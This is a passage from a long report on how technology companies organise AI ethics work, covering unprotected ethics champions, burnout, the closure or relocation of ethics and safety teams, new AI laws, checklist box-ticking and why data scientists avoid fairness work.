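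Champions who lack authority are also blamed personally when they raise a warning. A reviewer can justify delaying a launch by pointing to a written rule, but when a champion asks for the same delay as a favour, the product team just sees someone causing trouble. Sam said that speaking loudly in favour of slowing a product down "was a risky thing to do" because the process had no place for it.

Dave started the AI ethics work at his previous company and left because of this pressure. He expected that if a serious problem came up around a launch, he would be the one to see it and would have to become a whistleblower without protection. He also noted that companies often rely on fairly junior people to tell a team to cancel a product.

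Many interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies, said the colleagues who treated the work as a vocation were the ones who "inhabit marginalized identities". They had experienced discrimination themselves, so they felt more strongly about it and found it harder to stay silent. Some of the hostility she met in professional settings reminded her of white supremacist forums, but she felt her position required her to respond diplomatically. Many participants also mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines.

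If Ayesha is right, staff who act out of conviction also tend to be vulnerable, and a company that relies on volunteers puts most of the burden on those with the least protection. The study makes this plausible but can't show how large the difference is. About half the interviewees were white and 60% were men, and the study didn't compare promotions, complaints or departures between groups.

### What the tactics give up

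Champions without authority have developed various ways to get colleagues to listen. Most of these methods connect an ethical concern to something the company already wants, so they help with only some concerns.

Kate rarely says "fairness" or "ethics" to a product team. She picks up the team's jargon and offers to help make a better product. This approach should work well for a speech recogniser that fails on some accents, because the people it fails are customers. It works less well for a CV-screening tool, which fails applicants rather than the employer who buys it. It is also an awkward way to argue that a product shouldn't exist, and several interviewees described problems where the right solution was to leave AI out of the feature.

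Other champions appeal to the company's reputation. Some practitioners interviewed by Rakova and colleagues asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found out. Others argued that it is cheaper to fix a problem before launch than after. Managers understand both arguments, but under them a harm matters only as much as the publicity or expense it would bring. A manager who decides that no journalist will notice can therefore dismiss the reputational argument without dealing with the harm.

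One practitioner took screenshots of an algorithm's worst outputs and shared them with influential colleagues. A screenshot is vivid and takes seconds to read, but it can only show a failure visible in a single output. If a hiring tool shortlists men more often than women, each decision may look reasonable, and the problem appears only in the totals.

Champions also choose whom to work with. Dave would find out who had the most influence on a team and make sure that person was there when he presented his results. Ethics staff in the same study spent more time with teams that cared, and sometimes gave up on indifferent ones. This is sensible for someone with too little time, and it probably prevents more harm per hour. But it leaves the indifferent teams unchecked, and their products may well need the most attention.

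Some ethics staff build automated tools that take very little effort to use, so more teams adopt them. But a team can run such a tool without discussing what a fair result would be, and then the engineers are back to asking what score they have to reach.

Richmond Wong studied a similar group in *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals' Values Work* (2021). User-experience professionals research how people use a product and design it accordingly. Wong interviewed some at large American technology companies and attended their meetups. These professionals tried to create room for their expertise on social values, make those values visible to colleagues, and change how their companies worked. Wong calls this "soft resistance" because they wanted to change the company as well as the product, but relied on the industry's own language and assumptions.

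Tactics such as describing harms as quality problems are much quieter than open dissent, and staff can keep using them. Rakova and colleagues compare responsible AI practitioners to what the management scholar Debra Meyerson called "tempered radicals", employees who stay in a company and change it through small, persistent steps. But someone who spends years describing harms as quality problems may never establish that the company should care about harm even when quality is fine. Neither study followed products to see which tactics changed them, so it is unclear how much less champions achieve by using the quiet ones.

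### Stress and burnout

The World Health Organization describes burnout as the result of chronic workplace stress. Its signs are exhaustion, cynicism about the job and a feeling of achieving less. The working conditions that champions describe seem likely to cause it, but there is little direct evidence that they do.

A few of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed described stress related to their responsible AI work. The researchers also noticed some voices change when the conversation turned to ethical tensions or accountability. By October 2020, about a year after the interviews, some interviewees had left their organisations. Rakova and colleagues treat these observations as a reason for further study, and the evidence supports little more than that. If 15% of staff in such jobs change employer in an ordinary year, about four of the 26 would have left anyway.

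Ali and colleagues report Dave's account, which at least links a particular cause, responsibility without protection, to stress and then to a resignation. They also warn that the extra burden could drive marginalised staff out through "sheer exhaustion". This is reasonable, but they didn't count how many people had left for this reason.

Neither study used a burnout questionnaire or compared ethics staff with engineers on the same products, who also face deadlines and reorganisations. Selection could also bias the results, because people who left exhausted may have been harder to reach, or freer to talk, than those still employed. The interviews are good evidence that this work makes some people uneasy, or unhappy enough to leave, and they offer plausible reasons why. They can't show how common burnout is or whether it affects ethics staff more than their colleagues.

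### How secure are the posts?

An official post solves some of a volunteer's problems by providing a salary and a job title for the work. But companies have repeatedly closed, split or moved teams with these posts.

Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The team had helped product designers apply the company's principles, and an earlier reorganisation had reduced it from about 30 people to seven. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, and said the number of people working on responsible AI in that office and in product teams had grown over six years.

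Meta split up its responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to its generative AI product group. The company said it would keep investing in responsible AI and that the staff would still support such work across Meta.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left, one of them in open disagreement with the company. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research.

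Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in July 2026, less than a year after joining from Meta. *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that a person familiar with her role told the Financial Times she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that OpenAI had no plans to replace her directly. A spokesperson said that ethics at OpenAI did not belong to one person or team, and that several research teams considered it as they built models. The head of safety systems and the chief futurist had also left recently.

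Nobody has publicly said why Bakalar left. She declined to comment, according to *«الأخلاق» تقدم استقالتها من «أوبن إيه آي»* (روزنر-الدين and كريدل, 2026), an Arabic version of the Financial Times report. *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* (波波夫, 2026), a Chinese commentary, attributes her exits from both companies to commercial pressure and links the first to the break-up of Meta's team. But that break-up was in 2023 and she stayed at Meta until August 2025, so it is not an obvious explanation for her move.

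In August 2026, news emerged that Google would move its AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops its Gemini models. From early September, the team would be part of global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests models for risks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots.

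According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, Google said it wanted to bring its safety and responsibility teams together to strengthen their influence on models and products. Helen King, the vice-president who leads the risk-assessment team being moved out of DeepMind, said that its work would not change and that it would keep its headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind and continue to publish research.

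Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says some members told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of the Gemini teams' work. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds a concern that the team would become worse at identifying risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Staff made these predictions before the transfer took place.

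These cases show that an official title, a large team or a public promise of resources is not enough to make an ethics post safe. They all reached the press because a post or team ended or was moved, and journalists rarely report on ethics teams that are left undisturbed. Technology companies also reorganise every kind of team, so the cases can't show that ethics posts are less secure than engineering posts.

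### Can closing a central team spread the work?

Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all responded to these events by saying that people elsewhere in the company would do the work. Ethics staff themselves provide some of the best arguments for this approach. The people whom Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted to join projects earlier, which is easier for someone who sits with the product team. They also complained that product teams tried to hand all the ethics work to them, even though only the product team fully understood the model. Having a central ethics team makes it easier for product teams to do this. While she was at OpenAI, Bakalar told a conference audience that ethics was everyone's responsibility, and that no single person should be the ethical centre of an AI company.

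However, moving an ethics specialist into a product team solves the problem of timing but not that of incentives. The specialist may now report to a manager whose success depends on the launch date and the usual metrics, which could make it harder to ask for a delay than it was from outside the team. Expertise may also suffer, because a few specialists who could train and check one another in a central team may each end up alone among people with other priorities.

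Shared responsibility can also mean that nobody takes responsibility. A practitioner in the study by Rakova and colleagues described co-workers responding to a new ethics problem with "Whose job is this?" Others came from organisations where sharing the work had helped, and they mentioned processes that held teams to their promises and ways to take a problem to senior management. This suggests that sharing the work can succeed if the company gives particular people the duty, the time and some power to insist.

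By this standard, Microsoft has the strongest case of the three. It kept a central office when it closed the ethics and society team and has continued to review sensitive uses, although that doesn't show whether anyone took over the closed team's work with designers. OpenAI's case is weaker. When Bakalar left, the company went from one dedicated ethicist to none, and it didn't say in its statement who now had time for the questions she worked on, including how people interact with AI and whether machines could be conscious.

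The argument doesn't fit Google's transfer, since Google was gathering teams and moving one of them away from the model developers. Google has moved ethics teams in both directions. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that an earlier ethics review team, RESIN, moved into the compliance unit of global affairs in 2022 for "more centralized governance". In April 2024, according to Google's *Building for our AI future*, the company moved responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled." Two years later, another team was leaving DeepMind for global affairs.

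Each reason is sensible by itself. A team close to the developers learns about problems early, but it may find it easier to criticise the developers from outside the laboratory. Leaving the laboratory doesn't necessarily make a team independent, though, because global affairs has its own interest in how the company looks to governments. Every move also disrupts the working relationships that ethics staff without formal authority depend on, even if the new position on the organisation chart is better.

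An outsider would need to know how many people did ethics work as their main job before and after a reorganisation to tell whether it spread the work or just reduced it. It would also help to know how early in a project product teams consulted them and how often a product changed as a result. The companies' public explanations include almost none of this. King's assurance about headcount comes closest, because Google could confirm it later by publishing one number.

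## Why do companies make ethics work a duty, and what changes when they do?

A company makes AI ethics work a duty by writing it into job descriptions, rules or release procedures, so that it no longer depends on an employee who champions it. This costs money and slows products down. Companies do it mainly because they fear larger losses otherwise, or because they hope to win customers. The work then becomes more regular and easier to defend, but easier to do badly without anyone noticing.

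### Why companies pay for it

*Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people from 13 companies, held between July and September 2023, to find out what had persuaded companies to prioritize responsible AI in the past. All 16 had seen or controlled how their company set its priorities. Companies rarely opposed AI ethics work, but they neglected it when something else seemed more urgent.

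Every interviewee mentioned the fear of bad press. Six found it useful to have a list of other companies' public failures ready, and a few took examples from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. But the same fear stopped one social media company from discussing its responsible AI work or releasing anything that made the work visible.

Nearly all of them also mentioned the law. Fines are one worry, but an interviewee at a large entertainment company pointed out that even a weak lawsuit could expose embarrassing internal documents. Possible future laws matter too. One interviewee in finance said the company already followed stricter rules than it had to, in case the law changed. Another saw a reason to wait, because a future law might conflict with what the company had built.

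Customers have more influence in some industries than in others. Banks worry that people won't trust them with their money after a scandal. A small company in the hiring business had a commercial reason to care about applicants, because it needed the trust of underserved communities and of small employers that could not risk using a biased system.

Whether leaders believe in the work can depend on chance. One chief executive became interested after attending FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. A leader's interest was enough by itself only if the leader had unusual power, or if the company was small and its leaders agreed. One interviewee suggested that other executives are reluctant because they don't want to set a standard that people will later hold them to.

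All these motives compete with the need to make money. Ten of the 16 interviewees said that ethics work came second to the product's usefulness and the company's finances, and five said it was easier to get resources when business was good. Companies may therefore drop an ethics duty when business gets worse.

Deng and colleagues found four main arguments that practitioners use to get support from their teams and managers: the work can be made easier, it protects long-term profit and reputation, customers want it, and current or future law requires it. The list resembles what Wang and colleagues found, partly because the Wang study is one of the 161 that Deng and colleagues reviewed. The list leaves out leaders' beliefs, perhaps because staff can't do much about them.

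Job advertisements offer a rough test of how much law matters. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) looked at American advertisements for AI-related jobs between April 2024 and March 2025. Legal jobs were among the most likely to mention responsible AI, at 3.5%, followed by banking and research, both at 2.3%. This fits the idea that regulation drives investment, but the shares are small, and an employer can require ethics work without advertising it.

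The interviews are better evidence of which arguments seemed to work than of what leaders really thought. A manager who cares about fairness may still mention fines in a meeting because that argument is easier to defend. Wang and colleagues also recruited interviewees partly through their own contacts, and two of the three researchers worked for a company in the responsible AI business.

### Ethics washing

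Companies that mostly fear bad press may settle for looking responsible. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd made this complaint in *Owning Ethics* (2019), which Deng and colleagues cite for cases of companies adopting fairness tools mainly as public relations. Competition doesn't necessarily prevent this. The interviewee in entertainment told Wang and colleagues that AI companies were competing to demonstrate responsibility but didn't have to do much, because nobody agreed on how much was enough.

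Formal ethics requirements can be for show. Deng and colleagues describe studies of finance, human resources and healthcare in which organisations required fairness testing to signal their commitment, but rarely gave staff systematic support or assigned people with the expertise to do the tests.

One reply to this charge is that motives don't matter much to the people a product affects. An applicant benefits from a corrected ranking whether the company corrected it out of concern or to avoid a lawsuit. Self-interested programmes can also improve. Two of Wang and colleagues' interviewees thought that a performance of ethics could lead to real action. Staff can also quote a public promise back to managers. One interviewee said staff could cite a chief executive's letter about rigour and quality to present ethics work as something the company already wanted.

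The reply is convincing for harms that would also hurt the company, if outsiders can check whether the company has fixed them. It is weaker for harms that never reach the press or a court. Accusations of ethics washing can backfire if journalists treat an honest but unsuccessful attempt as harshly as an empty statement, because companies are then better off keeping quiet. Wang and colleagues suggest that journalists work with experts to distinguish the two. Outsiders can rarely know a company's motives, but they can ask whether an ethics programme has a budget and has changed any product.

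### What the law requires of large developers

Governments have recently turned some voluntary practices into legal duties, mostly for companies that develop the most capable models. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

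The Act treats CV-screening tools separately, as high-risk systems. Companies that sell them will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

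Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

Before these laws, a frontier safety framework was a promise that a company could drop with little consequence beyond some criticism. In California, a large developer can now face a penalty for breaking its own published framework, which should narrow the gap between policy and practice. But the company still writes the framework, and the threat of a penalty gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague commitments. Auditors can check whether staff follow the rules more easily than whether the rules prevent harm.

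Deng and colleagues worry that laws like these will produce paperwork with little effect. They recommend that regulators make companies justify trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found, instead of relying on exhaustive reports or rigid templates. They note that companies often create policies and jobs in anticipation of a law, so some of the effect of the American laws may have come before their start dates.

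### What staff gain from an assignment

An assigned duty gives staff permission to resist requests. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who build, study or oversee AI systems for fighting human trafficking. One worked with data about victims in an international organisation's protection unit. The unit did not share case records with law enforcement, and its mandate made that refusal legitimate.

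The law can help senior managers in a similar way. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, quote an Australian practitioner who thought regulation let chief executives adopt a moral position without having to defend it to shareholders.

Being assigned ethics work can also bring time and money, though not always. One team in Do-Ngoc and Carmel's study developed a screening tool for workers who might be victims of exploitation. A researcher on the team said a research institute gave them the "luxury of time", which made fieldwork and repeated redesign possible. Another interviewee had a fellowship to build a tool that assessed the risk of forced labour at sea. The interviewee concluded that the work would require long periods with the tool's intended users, but the fellowship provided no resources or contacts for that. The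 prototype remained unfinished and the interviewee lost motivation.

Ethics work assigned to a post can continue after the person in that post leaves. One interviewee described anti-trafficking tools that organisations abandoned when staff left. The worker-screening tool survived a move between institutions because a partner organisation took responsibility for it. Documentation also helps work continue, and staff have a reason to keep doing this laborious task when its quality counts towards performance targets. In earlier studies, colleagues could not explain what a model did because the team had kept poor records of how it chose its data and metrics.

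*Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) offers the best evidence of how the same people saw these changes over time. Vaast interviewed 55 AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023, including the 26 practitioners whose repeat interviews pointed to a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Deng and colleagues also cite the study as evidence that dedicated roles had improved matters and that practitioners feared their processes were turning into box-ticking.

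However, more than half of the original 55 weren't among the 26, and those who remained may have been happier with how things had gone. Generative AI also became widely known between the two rounds, and new laws were on the way. Vaast therefore can't show that assigning the work caused the change in people's attitudes.

### How a duty turns into box-ticking

The people who most fear that ethics work will become box-ticking are often those trying to do it properly. The practitioners who worried about this in Deng and colleagues' review blamed a lack of time and staff. Some had to run fairness tests on the product team's schedule and could only do superficial ones. More enforcement won't help them unless they also get more time, and it could weaken the motivation of staff who already cared.

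Lack of knowledge has a similar effect. In a 2023 study by Agathe Balayn and colleagues, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then picked some to argue that a model was fair. If an unfair CV-screening tool had a 30% chance of passing each of five metrics, and the results were independent, its chance of passing at least one would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Real metrics overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but choosing a metric after seeing the results still makes the test much easier to pass. The company could prevent this by making the team choose its metric beforehand and explain the choice.

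Sometimes a rule requires a document but nobody has the job of keeping it accurate. Deng and colleagues mention unclear ownership of documentation and the difficulty of updating it when models change quickly. For example, an engineer may write a good model card and then move to another team. If colleagues later replace the model without updating the card, it describes a system that no longer exists, but the company would still pass a check that only counts completed forms.

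Staff may also differ on what a requirement is for. *Algorithmic Accountability as a Virtue or a Mechanism?* compares AI developers who judge actions by their consequences with those who judge them by duties. The first group typically saw accountability as a way to ensure quality, while the second saw it as a virtue that they and their systems had to live up to. A company that explains its forms purely as quality control might satisfy the first group, but the second might think the explanation leaves out ethics.

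### Someone else's responsibility

Metcalf, Moss and boyd called people "ethics owners" if their job was to handle a technology company's ethical problems and turn public pressure into company practice. The job was fairly new in 2019, and its holders had to work within a Silicon Valley culture that trusted markets, technical fixes and the judgement of talented engineers. Like a central ethics team, an owner gives colleagues someone to hand the work to. The British trade association techUK now describes responsible AI practitioners more as "orchestrators" who coordinate the work of others.

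Staff passed responsibility to others even without an ethics owner. Orr and Davis interviewed 21 Australian practitioners, seven each from companies, the public sector and universities. All of them considered ethics a critical part of their work, but they assigned much of the responsibility to more powerful people and to whoever or whatever took over once the system was finished.

One practitioner said the first question was always whether something was legal, and that ethics was "nice to think about". Another described their company as highly ethical but couldn't remember what its motto stood for. Others said clients decided what a system should maximise. A practitioner at a technology provider compared the job to making guns that someone else fires. Some thought a machine that learns would inevitably make mistakes of its own.

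Each of these claims is partly true, since clients do set targets and users do unexpected things. The practitioners kept part of the responsibility because only they understood the technical choices, and one worried about making trade-offs "naively". Problems start when everyone relies on someone else. For example, an employer buys a CV-screening tool and assumes that the vendor has tested it. The vendor's engineers assume that recruiters will catch bad rankings, and the recruiters assume that a product on the market must be lawful. They have all acted honestly without anyone checking whether the tool is fair.

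Modular development makes the chain longer. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers who built systems from components that other people had made. The engineers often saw the questions in ethics guidelines as a matter for whoever worked before or after them in the chain. That year, an interviewee in manufacturing told Wang and colleagues about engineers who said they just made things and weren't responsible for how people used them.

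These studies predate much of today's regulation, but the attitude hasn't disappeared. A technology developer told Do-Ngoc and Carmel that ethics was up to the "applicator" of a technology because its creator could never know how people would apply it. This argument has some practical force for generative AI. Deng and colleagues explain that the developer of a foundation model may not see how people use the products built on it, while the company that builds a product may not know how the developer designed the model.

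In reply, *Excuses, excuses* argues that it is morally unjustifiable for AI developers to be central to the business of AI but marginal as moral agents. That may be right, but telling developers they are responsible doesn't give them the data they lack. A company can assign duties to its own staff, but it needs contracts or laws to bind its suppliers and customers. In Do-Ngoc and Carmel's study, one organisation that ran a chatbot for possible trafficking victims used contracts to limit how long its suppliers could keep users' data.

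### Fairness checklists, 2020 and 2024

Two studies led by Michael Madaio illustrate how one kind of duty developed. In the first, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), Madaio, Stark, Vaughan and Wallach designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from a dozen companies. They wanted something more practical than the many abstract statements of principle, but recognised that a procedure couldn't settle conflicts between values. Deng and colleagues report that teams rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work at the time.

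By 2024, Madaio and another group of colleagues had found data scientists and product managers who rewrote checklist items and built them into their existing tools and routines. This is a real change from ignoring checklists, but the two studies involved different people and can't show how many companies had changed.

Rewriting can make a checklist stronger or weaker. A team might change "check for unfair outcomes" to "compare shortlisting rates for men and women before each release", which is harder to evade. Or it might change the item to "consider whether a comparison is needed", which a busy engineer can tick with little thought. Someone who understands both the product and the reason for the item needs to check the new wording, so a company that expects a checklist to work without further attention has probably underestimated the work involved.

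### Can a rule replace judgement?

Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that people work out what a principle requires when they meet a particular data set, user or problem, and they doubt that ethics work consists of applying principles that others have already settled. They also argue that apparently technical choices are often ethical ones. For example, the team behind the worker-screening tool considered collecting photographs to tell apart workers with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the developers decided it was too risky for the workers and left the photographs out. An assessment of the finished tool might miss this decision because the tool contains no photographs.

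In their account, an ethical concern can get lost at four points. People may not notice it, or may decide that something else matters more. They may want to act but lack the authority or resources, or leave the problem to someone else. The concern may also affect the design but disappear later, when a team narrows the feature or stops maintaining the system. More training might help people notice a concern, but it would do little for someone who has already noticed it and has no power to act.

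Do-Ngoc and Carmel conclude that a checklist alone may be too rigid. They recommend that teams record their reasoning, including the alternatives they rejected and what they chose not to collect. But their interviews also give a reason to use fixed questions. One person who worked on data-driven investigations had almost nothing to say when asked about the risk of racial profiling. Another dismissed the privacy of people in cases that involved exploitation. Both were using their judgement, and their jobs had taught them to look for hidden victims. A compulsory question about profiling wouldn't guarantee a good answer, but it would make the risk harder to overlook.

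A sensible duty would therefore set the questions staff must answer but let them use judgement in answering. The study is small, relies on what people said about their own work, and includes police and charities as well as companies. That mixture is useful because many interviewees were strongly committed to a social cause, and some concerns still got lost. So commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation when this happens in companies.

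### When a duty is done well

Staff do assigned ethics work better when they have time for it and someone will act on what they find. Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that people were more able to act on a concern when they had spare time and resources, a clear mandate, and an organisation that would continue the work. Experience in more than one field also helped people question their own assumptions. Deng and colleagues likewise recommend dedicated staff and a known way to take a problem to someone with the power to decide.

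The duty also has to fit how people build products. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, organisations struggled to use guidelines published by large technology companies, largely because the guidelines weren't tied to particular stages of development. Teams may do better with forms they helped design. Researchers developed an impact assessment with AI developers and compliance specialists, and users praised it for matching the EU's requirements and being practical.

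Ethics staff usually want to join a project at the start, but a large company may have too many projects for that. An interviewee at a big financial company told Wang and colleagues that thousands of teams were working on models at any one time and that 80% of the models never got beyond a trial. A reasonable compromise would be to ask a few questions about every project and do a full assessment once a team decides to turn a prototype into a product. The assessment would still come before the launch date becomes the team's main concern.

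Some companies reward teams for doing ethics work well. At a large manufacturer, ethics staff reduced the compliance paperwork for teams that could show they had taken ethical concerns seriously. At a social media company, ethics staff and the product team agreed on a delay of a fixed number of weeks, during which the product team had to show effort on the problem. Product teams accepted this because they knew when the delay would end. But an agreement like this also needs a test at the end, because effort doesn't help users if the problem remains.

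Organisational support seems to help make ethics work a normal part of the job. In a 2024 study, Gianmario Voria and colleagues found that fairness testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where their organisations explicitly supported them in learning to use the tools. This is roughly what self-determination theory would predict. A team can also form the habit without conviction, but it will at least run the test without being reminded.

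Most of this evidence comes from practitioners describing what helped them, and they may prefer whatever makes their own jobs easier. The conditions also cost money. Startups often understand why they should test for bias but are trying to survive and have no dedicated ethics staff. Deng and colleagues consider it an open question how a ten-person company could assign someone this work and still give them time to do it.

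## Why do some staff avoid ethics work, and what makes them take it seriously?

Some staff avoid AI ethics work even when co-workers give them a lot of help with it. Nahar and colleagues saw this at a technology company that wanted all its teams to adopt AI ethics practices and had asked the researchers for help. The researchers expected to improve the company's templates, checklists and audits, but found that getting data scientists to care about any of these was the bigger problem.

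### Twenty-two hours in one company

Between April and November 2023, the researchers sat in on three meetings of the company's ethics staff, eight project meetings, and four working sessions between one of the ethics staff and a data scientist. They also interviewed five people and spoke informally with two developers. This came to about 22 hours of observation and more than 50 pages of notes.

The ethics staff had broken ethics work into steps, trained people to do it, coached them and checked on their progress. The data scientists did the minimum when their managers directly asked them to do this work, and otherwise mostly ignored it. In the project meetings that included ethics staff, ethics came up once, in passing.

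One data scientist using a system design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation and traced only the data sources she needed for her immediate task. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the company made them compulsory. Another team filled them in afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

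Nahar and colleagues observed this behaviour directly instead of relying on interviews alone. But they studied a single company, attended only meetings and working sessions, and could not record them. They had also been helping the ethics staff, so they may have noticed a lack of interest more readily than a fault in the templates. The coaching didn't remove the client deadlines, which teams treated as far more urgent.

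### Reasons for avoidance

The data scientist who saw no concerns apparently thought ethics was irrelevant to the project. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage encourages this view by presenting fairness as a matter of race and gender, so that people whose data include neither conclude that ethics doesn't apply to their work and overlook privacy, safety or unfairness to other groups. Their guess fits the comments of a participant in their later experiment who worked on tools that generate code. The participant called racial bias in predictions of reoffending "the cliché example" and said it had nothing to do with code.

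According to Deng and colleagues, studies published between 2019 and 2022 often found developers who had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Later studies report more awareness. Practitioners ranked privacy first in all four surveys that asked them to rank ethical concerns, probably because privacy laws had already made companies consider it. Staff may therefore judge relevance more by the law and the news than by the system they are building.

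Lack of time can also keep people from ethics work, even when they accept that it matters. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners said their coworkers chose other work because it came with more resources. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) draws on accounts from practitioners in various industries, who described workplaces that put speed and measurable performance ahead of ethical reflection. It uses the term "bounded ethical rationality" for the way moral reasoning narrows under deadlines and targets. An engineer in this position may fail to consider a harm at all, rather than deciding to ignore it.

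*Beyond the Algorithm* concludes that ethical failures come more from these pressures than from individual indifference. That may be too generous, because the practitioners were describing their own profession, and pressure is a more comfortable explanation than indifference.

More time wouldn't help much if careful work also puts people at a disadvantage. The best examples of bad incentives come from interviews with 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American AI companies in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022). One entrepreneur had used varied data so that the company's models would work on more kinds of people. This made its accuracy figures look worse than those of competitors who used more uniform data, which hurt the company's credibility. Another said that outsiders wanted to see accuracy of at least 90%, so if the right answer wasn't among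 the model's top three guesses often enough, the company would count the top five instead.

Staff can also avoid ethics work because they lack the skills for it. Deng and colleagues report that many practitioners who want to use fairness toolkits don't understand the difference between common measures, such as disparate impact and equal opportunity. Disparate impact compares how often each group gets a good outcome, while equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among people who deserve that outcome.

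The two tests can disagree about the same tool. Suppose a CV-screening tool shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, as in the earlier example, and everyone it shortlists is qualified. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.7, which suggests a problem. But if the applicants include 400 qualified men and 280 qualified women, the tool has shortlisted 75% of each and passes the second test perfectly. A data scientist who can't explain this has an understandable reason to leave the section blank. Others try simple fixes that don't work, such as deleting the column that records each applicant's sex, which the model can often infer from the rest of the CV.

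Finally, some staff distrust the programme itself. A practitioner in the 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues said that fairness was "just a small checkbox" for many companies. Someone who believes this has little reason to put effort into ethics forms, and a team that completes its templates only to satisfy clients may believe it too. Distrust is the explanation with the weakest evidence, because people who dislike paperwork may call it meaningless to justify skipping it. None of these studies measured trust first and then checked who did the ethics work.

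### Compliance and resistance in start-ups

The entrepreneurs in Winecoff and Watkins's study were mostly reacting to investors, customers and regulators, since few had a large company's ethics rules to follow. The researchers described these reactions using a scale by the management scholar Christine Oliver, which runs from accepting an outside demand to openly defying or trying to control it. Concealment, in which an organisation only appears to comply, is in the middle.

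In their marketing, many entrepreneurs concealed their doubts about the term "AI". They thought it had no precise meaning but used it because investors and clients expected it. They said they were much more careful in their technical work than in their sales pitches. This decoupling of practice from image is unusual because the practice was better than the image.

A few were openly defiant. One company listed extensive scientific references on its website, although most marketers would say that this doesn't sell a product. The references attracted the early users it wanted, so being defiant did the company little harm.

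The entrepreneurs' reactions to regulation are more relevant to AI ethics work. Most supported privacy rules, and some followed strict practices before the law required it. One company had put off adapting by operating where the law was weaker, but its founder expected this to work only for a while.

Those who dealt with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, were much less happy. All but one who discussed its approval process found it a legal or financial burden. Some looked for loopholes or worked in areas where the rules were unclear. One company eventually dropped AI products that its representative thought could save lives, partly because of the approval process, and moved to a business she considered more profitable but less useful.

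Winecoff and Watkins suggest that people internalize a rule more fully when it matches their values, as privacy rules matched these entrepreneurs' belief in personal autonomy. They also offer a simpler explanation, which is that privacy rules apply to everyone in much the same way, whereas FDA approval varies from case to case and takes money and expertise that a start-up may not have. The second explanation seems at least as good, because the entrepreneurs agreed that the FDA should protect patients. Telling them more about harm to patients wouldn't have reduced their resistance, but a cheaper and more predictable process might have.

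Three companies had designed their algorithms to work equally well for different racial groups. Other entrepreneurs knew that AI systems could be biased but thought race was irrelevant to their models, or a priority only in fields such as healthcare and finance. Many also talked about "democratising" technology, by which they meant giving more people access to it. Someone with this aim can sincerely believe they are doing good without checking whether the product works equally well for all its users.

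The study is small and exploratory, and Winecoff and Watkins say they didn't cover any one theme in much depth. Most of its subjects also had more control over their company's direction than an ordinary engineer, who usually can't move the company into another market to avoid a review process they dislike.

### When is avoidance reasonable?

Sometimes the ethics form doesn't fit the system. More than 100 of the papers Deng and colleagues reviewed describe AI ethics tools and guidelines as too abstract for the work people do. Standard fairness toolkits were designed for systems that sort people or things into categories, so they are little use to a team checking whether its chatbot emotionally manipulates users or makes things up. Most tools also examine a model's outputs, so a data scientist who prepares training data may face questions about outputs that don't exist yet.

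A team loses nothing by skipping a question like this, and may have more time for a test that matters. The same goes for low-stakes systems. If a company has one specialist and 50 projects, the specialist should probably spend a week on the CV-screening tool and an hour on the tool that sorts the company's own server logs.

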